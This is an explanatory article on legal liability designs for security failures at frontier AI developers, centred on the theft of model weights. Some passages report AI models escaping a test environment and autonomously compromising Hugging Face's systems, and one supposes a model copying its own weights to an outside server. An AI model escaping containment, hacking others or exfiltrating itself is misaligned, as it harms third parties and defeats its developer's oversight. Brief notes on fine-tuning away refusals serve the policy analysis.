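# Process-based and outcome-based liability for security failures at frontier AI developers

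## Model weights, security failures and the basic legal terms

Process-based and outcome-based liability are two ways of holding a company legally responsible for poor security. A process-based penalty applies to a company that lacks a required safeguard, whether or not anyone has broken in. An outcome-based penalty applies only after a break-in, or only after a break-in has harmed someone. US health privacy rules, data-breach statutes and securities regulation all contain versions of these penalties. Since 2024 legislators have also been deciding which kind to apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of that debate concerns model weights.

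### What a thief gets

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs become useful. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and combines them arithmetically with the user's input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do this.

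Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND that gave the field most of its vocabulary, put the size of GPT-4's weights in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. The weights embody the results of that spending, along with the training data and years of improvements in method. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and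 a thief might be able to infer it from them.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets that model but not the developer's skill to build its successor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this skill is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, whereas weights form a single digital artifact.

The safeguards on a commercial model do little to stop someone who steals its weights from misusing them. Some safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so they are absent when the weights run on other hardware. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, describes several of these, including customer checks and classifiers, which are smaller models that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, because the developer has trained the model to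 refuse certain requests. A little further training can remove these refusals. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, can do this while preserving the model's general performance. At the time, researchers had no safety training that withstood such fine-tuning.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It still has its own copy, but so does the thief, and so does anyone the thief has shared the weights with. The developer can fix the vulnerability and train a new model, but it cannot disable the old one on other people's machines. This matters legally because courts usually remedy a wrong by ordering the return of what was taken or payment for what was lost. Returning one copy does not remove the others, and the loss may fall on strangers years later,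 when someone uses the stolen weights.

### Security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to reach them. RAND interviewed about thirty experts and catalogued 38 ways an attacker might reach the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It also defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

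| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software interfaces that make copying hard |
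| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND defined its security levels by results. An SL3 system, for example, is one that "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for that level. RAND also lists measures for each level, but these are estimates of the minimum needed, and it warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A statute that required "SL3 security" without further detail would therefore be ambiguous. It could mean that a company must install the listed measures or that it must actually withstand the specified attackers. Experts disagreed about how far installing the measures for the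 upper levels would ensure that a company could withstand the corresponding attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was unattainable at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers has since begun work on a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Until SL5 is achievable, a leading state that makes a developer its top priority could still steal the developer's weights even if the developer takes every known precaution.

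### What developers promise

Developers set out their security commitments in frontier AI frameworks, published documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The promises vary a good deal, and only some developers commit to security measures for their weights.

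Anthropic's framework refers to RAND's levels, and it also shows how a voluntary commitment can change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had put adequate safety and security measures in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the older scheme as a ladder of capability levels with required mitigations at each, backed by a commitment to pause. But from May 2025, the scheme's security standard for Anthropic's most capable models, called ASL-3, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that widespread misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. RAND's SL3, by contrast, requires protection against insiders.

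In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security roughly in line with SL4 appears only among the industry-wide recommendations, for models that could substitute for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. It publishes its further goals in a roadmap but does not treat them as hard commitments either. It argues that if one developer stopped to build defenses while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Whether or not that excuses Anthropic from committing alone, it also supports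 a rule that binds every developer.

The controls are concrete enough for a legislator to list. Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plans for ASL-3 included giving employees only temporary access to weights, after another employee's approval and a prompt on a hardware device. They also included research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and decoy weights to catch intruders. Developers also sometimes act without legal compulsion. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. However, the company chose the standard and will itself judge whether it has met it.

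### The public record of theft

There are almost no confirmed cases of model weights being stolen or leaked. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, in the years before its study, involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in 2026 either, although two events that year are easy to mistake for weight theft.

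In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). The attack was a compromise, meaning unauthorized access to protected systems. "Escape" means that the models acted outside the test environment, which is different from someone stealing a copy of their weights.

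eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, in this case Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copier never touches the weights and can work through ordinary customer access. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because it too can reproduce much of what a model does. But distillation is not exfiltration, which is the unauthorized copying of data out of the systems that hold it, and requiring a second person to approve access to the weights would not stop it.

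The short record of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such attackers often stay hidden for years. It is also hard to know how well anyone can detect these thefts. A penalty that applies only after a confirmed theft would have applied in almost no cases so far, so evidence about how such penalties change behavior has to come from other industries.

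### From missing control to harm

A security failure can lead to injury in four steps. The first is the absence of a security control, meaning a specific safeguard such as encryption or two-person approval. The second is intrusion, in which someone uses the gap to get into the systems around the weights. The third is exfiltration, in which the intruder moves a copy of the weights out. The fourth is downstream harm, in which someone uses the copy to injure others, perhaps after training away its refusals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, includes a scenario of this type in which a state hacks an American developer and takes the weights of a very powerful model.

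The chain can stop at any point. Many gaps are never exploited, and an intruder may reach the company's network without reaching the weights. Some controls are designed to stop the chain partway. Thiergart and colleagues specify a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, so that a copy cannot get out even if other defenses have failed. At a cap of one million bits per second, a one-terabyte copy (eight trillion bits) would need about three months to pass through, and the developer might notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

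A theft of model weights does not prove that a required control was missing. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one type of attack do not make up for weak ones against another, and a single forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine can be enough for a theft. A well-equipped state may also use software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

The number of companies a penalty can reach depends on which link in the causal chain triggers it. As an invented example, suppose a missing control leads to an intrusion one time in ten, an intruder steals the weights one time in five, and a stolen copy injures people one time in ten. Of 500 companies with the same gap, 50 suffer an intrusion, ten lose their weights, and one theft ends in injury. A penalty for the missing control can reach all 500 companies, while a penalty for downstream harm reaches only one, which was no more careless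 than the rest. However, most of the 500 can fairly ask what harm they did, whereas nobody can dismiss the gap as a technicality at the company whose stolen weights led to injury.

### Legal terms

*Regulation* means binding rules that a government sets for how companies behave, usually with an agency to inspect companies and enforce the rules. *Liability*, in its narrow sense, is the obligation to answer in court for harm, normally by paying the person harmed. Lawyers also use the word more loosely for any legal exposure, including fines. "Process-based liability" can exist when nobody has been harmed only in that looser sense.

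A *civil penalty* is money that a company pays to the government for breaking a rule, and it is separate from criminal punishment. An agency or an attorney general (a government's chief legal officer) brings the case, and the statute typically sets or caps the amount. The government does not have to prove that anyone was injured unless the statute makes injury part of the violation. In a *private lawsuit*, the injured person or business sues and receives any damages. They generally have to prove that they were injured and that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the claim is for *negligence*, they must also prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which *strict liability* does not require. Someone hurt in an attack that used stolen weights would have to trace the attack to a copy of the weights and that copy to the theft. In a negligence case, they would also have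 to connect the theft to a precaution that the developer should have taken but did not.

Rules also differ in when they apply. A rule is *ex ante* if it applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to install certain controls. *Certified Safe* proposes a demanding kind of ex ante rule called approval regulation, under which a company may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. In 1937, more than 100 people died after an American manufacturer sold a liquid strep medicine that it had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity. Congress responded the next year by applying this approach to drugs, requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new one.

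*Ex post* rules apply after the harm. The company chooses its own precautions and has to pay if they fail. Private suits for damages are nearly always ex post, but a civil penalty can be ex ante or ex post, depending on whether it punishes a missing control or a breach. An ex post rule can still influence a company before any harm occurs. *Certified Safe* treats the prospect of negligence liability as one more cost in a developer's calculation of risk. A developer that expects to pay for a theft has a reason to prevent it, and that reason is stronger if the developer also expects someone to discover the theft and trace the damage back to it.

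## What triggers the penalty: a missing control, a compromise or a harm

A legislator can attach a penalty to any step from a missing control, through a compromise, to an injury. The surest way to tell these designs apart is to look at what the government or the plaintiff has to prove.

A *process-based penalty* requires proof only that the developer lacked a required control or skipped a required procedure. An *outcome-based penalty* requires proof that something went wrong, and it can take two forms. A *compromise penalty* applies once someone has accessed, altered or copied protected systems or weights without authorization. A *harm penalty* applies only once a compromise has caused injury or loss to people outside the company, for example through an attack that used a stolen model.

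Economists who study law draw a similar distinction between sanctions for acts and sanctions for harm. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) gives the example of a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety rule requires. A fine for the missing sprinklers is a sanction for an act, because the hotel owes it whether or not there is a fire. Damages after a fire are a sanction for harm. Model theft is hard to place in either category, because the developer loses a secret as soon as a thief copies the weights, but everyone else faces only a danger, as guests do in a hotel without sprinklers. A penalty for a compromise may therefore apply before the public suffers any loss.

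The event that prompts a case can differ from what the regulator has to prove. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a survey of 123 works on liability for insecure software, points out that regulators can punish a missed standard alone but often act only after news of a breach. A fine in such a case is still process-based, since the regulator could win without mentioning the breach. But if the regulator looks for missed standards only after a breach makes the news, a developer that has missed a standard but had no breach faces little risk of a fine.

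### Fault, enforcement and wording

What triggers a penalty is a separate question from whether the penalty requires fault, though the two are easy to confuse. Process-based penalties sound like negligence because both involve precautions, and outcome-based penalties sound like strict liability. Suppose the hotel's contractor secretly left the sprinklers unconnected to the water supply. A strict rule would still fine the owner, while a fault-based rule would do so only if a careful owner would have noticed. Neither fine depends on a fire. A penalty that does depend on a fire can also either excuse careful owners or make them pay.

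The trigger also doesn't determine who brings the case. Tort suits (private claims for wrongs such as negligence) normally follow harm, but Shavell treats when the law intervenes and who enforces it as separate choices, and existing law includes less familiar combinations. A person can bring a private action before any harm occurs, by asking a court to stop a neighbor from keeping ferocious dogs. Public sanctions can depend on harm, as when the state punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Garoupa and Obidzinski also observe in *The Scope of Punishment* that public enforcement uses both harm-based sanctions, usually in criminal law, and act-based ones, which are very common in regulation.

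The trigger can also be worded precisely or broadly. A statute can require two people to approve each use of the weights, or it can require "reasonable cybersecurity measures" and leave courts to decide what those are. DFRLab associates explicit standards with regulation and case-by-case judgment with tort law, though many writers in its survey favor mixtures. An outcome trigger can likewise be precise, such as "any copying of model weights", or broad, such as "a serious security incident".

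The invented rules below combine these features in different ways.

| Rule | Trigger | Is care a defense? | Who brings the case | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state fines a developer for each day its weights are unencrypted | Missing control | No | Government | Precise |
| Customers can get a court order against a developer whose security is unreasonable | Missing control | Yes | Private party | Broad |
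| The state fines a developer after any "serious security incident" | Compromise | No | Government | Broad |
| Each customer collects $500 if someone copies the weights, unless the developer used two-person approval | Compromise | Yes | Private party | Precise |
| The state fines a developer if stolen weights kill someone, unless it had every control on a list | Downstream harm | Yes | Government | Precise |
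| Anyone who suffers "serious harm" through stolen weights can collect from the developer | Downstream harm | No | Private party | Broad |

### Why negligence needs a lapse and a harm

Legislators can combine these features as they like, but negligence law, which judges developed, already requires the plaintiff to prove both a lapse in care and an injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hurts nobody. The driver may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. The ticket is a process-based penalty, while negligence liability is outcome-based but also requires fault.

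A negligence claim requires a loss because damages are meant to repay one. It also requires a lapse in care because negligence law leaves the cost of an accident with the victim if the defendant took reasonable care. Reasonable care means more than following common practice, since a whole industry can be careless, but Choi would not expect developers to adopt cutting-edge research that few people yet use. On that view, a developer would probably not be negligent merely for lacking SL5 security, which nobody had achieved when RAND defined it.

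Ramakrishnan adds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury. Suppose a developer neglects two-person approval, and a state then steals the weights through an unknown flaw in a chip. If two-person approval would not have prevented the theft, its absence does not support a negligence claim.

Some scholars think this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax it when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A plaintiff could use this reasoning against a developer that let employees use the weights on their own, if an employee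 then stole them. It would help less where the thief's method is unknown, because the plaintiff could not show that the theft was of the kind the missing control was meant to prevent.

A process-based rule can also matter in a negligence case. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. A missing control might therefore lead to a fine before anything has happened, and later help an injured person win damages. Courts normally treat compliance with the statute as necessary but not sufficient to avoid a finding of negligence, unless the legislature has created a safe harbor, a rule that shields companies meeting a stated standard.

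### Rules about technology, performance and management

A legislator has to decide what to require before penalizing a missing control. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulations by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules apply when the company acts, and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to results and leave the method to the company. Management-based rules apply to planning, and require the company to study its own risks and write procedures to control them.

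A security rule that requires developers to encrypt model weights is technology-based. One that requires them to withstand the attackers in RAND's SL3 is performance-based. One that requires them to write a frontier AI framework, but lets them choose the safeguards, is management-based.

Management-based rules differ in what counts as a violation. Rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry processors to identify the steps at which they can control contamination, set a limit for each and keep records for inspectors. A processor can break these rules by having an inadequate plan or by shipping contaminated food, so the rules have both a process-based and an outcome-based trigger. A much weaker Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow their plans, which remain confidential. A security law on that model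 would penalize a developer for having no plan but not for ignoring the one it had.

Coglianese and Lazer consider technology-based rules workable where companies are alike and their technology is stable, and performance-based rules workable where the government can measure results cheaply. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Weight security is fairly close to that, because skilled thieves hide their thefts and defenses change quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favor management-based rules for AI in general, mainly because the technology varies so much and has so many uses, from driving cars to sorting job applicants. This argument is weaker for weight security, because a handful of developers are guarding the same kind of file and a control such as two-person approval could suit all of them.

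A performance-based rule can carry a process-based penalty. For example, a regulator could hire testers to attack a developer's systems with the developer's permission, and fine the developer if they got in. The fine would be process-based because the testers' access was authorized, so it would punish inadequate protection before any compromise. If the regulator instead fined the developer only after a real thief got in, the same performance standard would carry a compromise penalty. Some scholars use "process-based" to mean only management-based rules, which can cause confusion because a process-based penalty can also enforce a technology-based rule, such as a duty to encrypt.

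### Four cases

The next table applies each penalty on its own to four invented cases. It assumes that care is no defense to the outcome-based penalties.

| Case | Penalty for a missing control | Penalty for a compromise | Penalty for downstream harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** A required control is missing and nothing happens | Developer pays | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing |
| **B:** Controls are sound and a state steals the weights | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays | Developer pays nothing unless someone uses the weights to cause harm |
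| **C:** A required control is missing and a theft goes unnoticed for a year | Developer pays once someone finds the gap | Developer pays once someone finds the theft | Developer pays nothing unless someone uses the weights to cause harm |
| **D:** Someone uses stolen weights to injure people | Developer pays only if a required control was missing | Developer pays | Developer pays |

Only the process-based penalty applies in Case A. In Case B, the developer pays a compromise penalty even though it did everything the law required. DFRLab asks whether it is fair to hold a company as responsible for a hack by a nation-state as for one by ordinary criminals. A legislator could excuse careful developers, but someone would then have to examine the developer's controls after every theft.

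In Case C, nobody knows of the theft for a year. During that time, an inspector could still find the missing control and fine the developer for it. A compromise penalty could not be imposed until someone noticed the theft. Even then, a harm penalty might not apply, since the thief may not yet have harmed anyone with the weights.

In Case D, it also matters who receives the money. Civil penalties go to the government, so injured people need a separate right to compensation. Without one, they bear their own losses under a purely process-based design, whether the developer pays a large fine or pays nothing because its controls were sound.

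An ordinary negligence suit by an outsider could succeed only in Case D, and only if a lapse led to the theft. Case A involves no injury, Case B involves no lapse, and in Case C nobody outside the company has been harmed yet.

### Harder examples

Suppose an engineer with permission to use a model's weights copies them to a personal drive and publishes them. If a statute defines a compromise as unauthorized access, this leak may not count, because the engineer's access was authorized. A definition that includes unauthorized copying would cover it. A process-based penalty depends instead on whether the developer had the controls the law required. A developer could follow a two-person rule exactly and still have a leak if two employees acted together.

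A blocked theft can be a compromise without being exfiltration. An intruder might reach the weights and begin copying them, but a cap on outgoing data might give staff time to stop the transfer. A penalty for any compromise would then apply even though the developer's last defense worked, while a penalty for exfiltration would not. If the intruder never got past the login page, neither penalty would apply, although the investigation might still find a missing control. Criminal law does punish failed attempts, as Shavell notes, but it punishes the person who made the attempt, which here would be the intruder rather than the developer.

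Distillation, or training a new model on another's outputs, usually falls outside all three penalties. The copier queries the model as a customer, so there is no compromise unless the statute treats access under a false name, or in breach of the customer terms, as unauthorized. A process-based penalty would apply only if the required controls included some against distillation, such as limits on bulk queries. If a harm penalty covered only injuries from stolen weights, it would not apply to the same injuries caused by a distilled model.

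A developer's own AI agent may also break into someone else's system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A penalty for the theft of a developer's own weights would not apply to OpenAI, because Hugging Face suffered the compromise. A process-based penalty could apply if the law required controls to keep models inside their test environments. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) instead sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused others to access them, without permission (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from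 hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

LASST's private claim depends on a security compromise, but what OpenAI allegedly knew also matters. To keep OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST relies on a California law in force since January 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including what OpenAI knew.

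The same law would give limited help if a model copied its own weights to an outside server. This would be exfiltration, because the transfer was unauthorized. Whether it was also a compromise might depend on whether the "someone" in the statute could be a model. Drafters can avoid this problem by describing the event without saying who or what must carry it out. If the copy then hurt people, the California law would stop the developer from using the model's autonomy as a defense. If it hurt nobody, there would be no harm to sue over, so any penalty would have to come from a rule about controls or compromises.

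### Stolen weights in tort law

Case D would probably reach a court as a tort claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that negligence already covers careless storage of AI systems as well as careless development and release. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that guards its weights poorly against insiders, and an employee who steals the model and uses it to kill many people. In Ramakrishnan's view, the victims could sue for negligence, because the general duty to take reasonable care can include a duty not to enable someone else's crime.

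The closest precedent Ramakrishnan cites is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court recognized that those who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Courts are more willing to impose such a duty where the harm is severe and highly foreseeable, so the comparison is strongest for a model whose dangerous abilities the developer has already documented. It is weaker for a model with many ordinary uses and no known capacity for mass harm.

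Products liability, the law of defective products, is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. It appeals to some scholars of AI because parts of it allow injured people to recover damages without proving carelessness. Courts disagree about whether software is a product at all. Even if an AI model is a product, Ramakrishnan objects that products liability applies to harm that comes through a sale or other distribution, and a developer does not sell or distribute the copy that a thief takes from storage. The same problem arises if an adversary intercepts weights on their way to a government laboratory for testing. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI representatives, with armed security, have carried weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

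Some courts already apply products liability to rented and loaned goods, and courts could stretch it further to cover storage. Ramakrishnan considers that step too large, because rentals and loans still involve commercial distribution. A broader definition might also make hobbyists liable for defects in free models that they pass on, since products liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution.

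Jurors would also examine different things under products liability and negligence. Under a standard California instruction on defective design, they weigh a product's risks and benefits against those of a safer design. Under the instruction on negligence, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of products liability for AI, argues that plaintiffs can present a developer's choices during training and testing as evidence of a defective product. That argument works better for a model that gives dangerous advice than for a stolen one, which may work exactly as its developer intended. The developer's carelessness may instead lie in how it controlled access to the server.

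Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would make a developer liable for harm however careful it had been. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes it for advanced AI, which he compares to dynamite blasting, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. The theft of weights alone would therefore be a poor fit, though the injuries in Case D could qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the storage of explosives in populated areas as an existing example, but add that courts are reluctant to recognize new ones. One factor in whether an activity qualifies is whether reasonable care can reduce the risk. For weights, that depends on the thief, because good security can stop many criminals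 but perhaps not a leading state.

Negligence therefore remains the most likely basis for a suit over stolen weights, but the claim could fail. Courts sometimes refuse to hold a company responsible for a criminal's actions because they consider the crime unforeseeable or think liability would be bad policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to gun manufacturers, whose responsibility for mass shootings varies from state to state. People harmed by the same stolen model could likewise recover damages in some states but not others.

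## Which penalty gives a developer better reasons to invest in security

A developer pays the full cost of protecting its model weights but receives only part of the benefit, because security also protects other people who could be harmed if the model were stolen. The law can correct this by making the developer pay for that harm or by fining it for missing security controls. Making the developer pay for harm gives it the better incentive if thefts are discovered and it can pay for the damage. Otherwise, fines work better, provided the regulator has chosen controls that prevent theft.

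### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of having its model weights stolen. Spending an extra $250 million a year on security would cut that to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $10 billion. These figures are invented.

The spending removes an 8% chance of an $11 billion loss, so it saves society $880 million a year, more than three times its cost. But the developer would bear only $1 billion of that loss, so it saves just 8% of $1 billion, or $80 million, and declines to spend the money.

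The developer will invest only if the law makes the investment worth another $170 million a year. Full liability, under which the developer pays for all the damage after any theft, adds $800 million (8% of $10 billion). But if investigators trace only one theft in five, liability adds only $160 million, and the developer still won't invest.

Suppose the state instead fines the developer $1 million for each day it lacks the required controls, and has a 50% chance of catching it. A developer that goes a full year without the controls and gets caught owes $365 million, so the expected fine is about $182 million, which is enough to justify investing in the controls.

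| Rule | Added by the law | Developer's total gain from investing | Does it spend the $250 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $0 | $80 million | No |
| Full liability, every theft traced | $800 million | $880 million | Yes |
| Full liability, one theft in five traced | $160 million | $240 million | No |
| Fine of $1 million a day, 50% chance of detection | $182 million | $262 million | Yes |

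Small changes in the example's numbers would change the result. Liability would give the developer enough reason to invest if investigators traced 22% of thefts, and the fine would no longer do so if the chance of detection fell to 46%. The example therefore can't settle which penalty is better in general, but it does show which two probabilities to compare. One is the chance that someone finds a theft that the thief is trying to hide, and the other is the chance that someone finds a security gap that may be present on the developer's premises all year.

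How well the fine works also depends on which control the regulator requires. Suppose the required control costs the same $250 million but cuts the risk only to 8%, which is worth $220 million to society. With a 50% chance of detection, the developer would rather risk the fine, because the control is worth only about $202 million to it. If inspectors caught every violation, the developer would install the control and society would lose $30 million a year. A fully liable developer would not buy this control and would have good reason to look for a better one.

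### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) is the classic comparison of the two approaches. The comparison depends on four factors: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

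A companion paper by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would do harm *h*, society is best off when the company minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under liability, the company instead minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

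where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the company's assets. It behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. In the worked example, *h* is $10 billion and tracing one theft in five makes *q* 0.2, so the developer acts as if a theft cost other people $2 billion. It would act the same way if investigators traced every theft but it had only $2 billion to pay with.

The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard based on the average. The most dangerous companies then spend too little on safety and the least dangerous spend too much. A frontier developer also knows its own systems and staff better than any regulator, but there are so few of these developers that a regulator could study each one and set its standard individually. Governments may also know more about the attackers than developers do, since state hacking operations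 often never become public. Shavell extends the model to cover a risk that only the regulator understands, and finds that regulation becomes more valuable when companies underestimate that risk. Both developers and regulators know little about how much damage a stolen model would do.

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it causes. Shavell's examples include hotel fires and dam collapses. Frontier developers have far more money than most hotel owners, but the harms people fear from their models are also far larger. An essay in Noema gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensating for those deaths would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

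A developer in this position would still take cheap precautions. Suppose a theft would do $1 trillion of damage and the developer could pay $100 billion. The $250 million program would reduce its expected liability by $8 billion a year, so it would go ahead. But suppose another $2 billion a year would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected damage to other people by $10 billion a year but the developer's expected liability by only about $1 billion, so the developer wouldn't spend the money. Liability is therefore least reliable as a reason to buy the most expensive defenses, which are meant to stop states.

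A fault-based rule partly solves the problem that a developer can't lose more than its assets. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with assets under $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer goes bankrupt in either case if the damage occurs, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

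The same reasoning applies to the developer that acts as if a theft cost others $2 billion. Under strict liability, the $250 million program saves it $160 million in expected damages, because it still pays for the thefts that get through. Under negligence, if the program counts as reasonable care, the developer escapes liability and saves $200 million (10% of $2 billion). Adding the $80 million it saves for itself brings the total to $280 million, which is more than the program costs, so it invests.

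Liability gives a developer weaker reasons to invest in security when it is likely to escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, the harm appears years later, or it is so widely spread that no victim finds it worth suing. Shavell has illnesses such as lung cancer in mind, but stolen weights could present all three difficulties. Even a developer may not know what its models are doing. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A victim would probably find it harder to identify a stolen copy running on a criminal's own machines.

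**Administrative cost.** Shavell (2012) shows that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must also check companies that never cause any. The paper argues that courts should therefore examine each case in more detail than inspectors do. This advantage is probably small for weight security, because inspecting a few developers should cost little compared with the sums at stake, and a lawsuit over stolen weights could be extremely expensive.

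Weight theft seems more like an environmental hazard than an ordinary accident, because the developer may escape suit and may be unable to pay for the harm in the worst cases. That favors regulation, though Shavell's model often recommends using both regulation and liability. In a numerical example, companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best regulatory standard, used alone, requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70, because liability induces all but the least dangerous companies to spend more than that. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing. The point at which liability stops helping depends on Shavell's numbers, but a developer that expects to be held liable for one theft in five is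 probably closer to the second case.

### When a developer cannot predict the court

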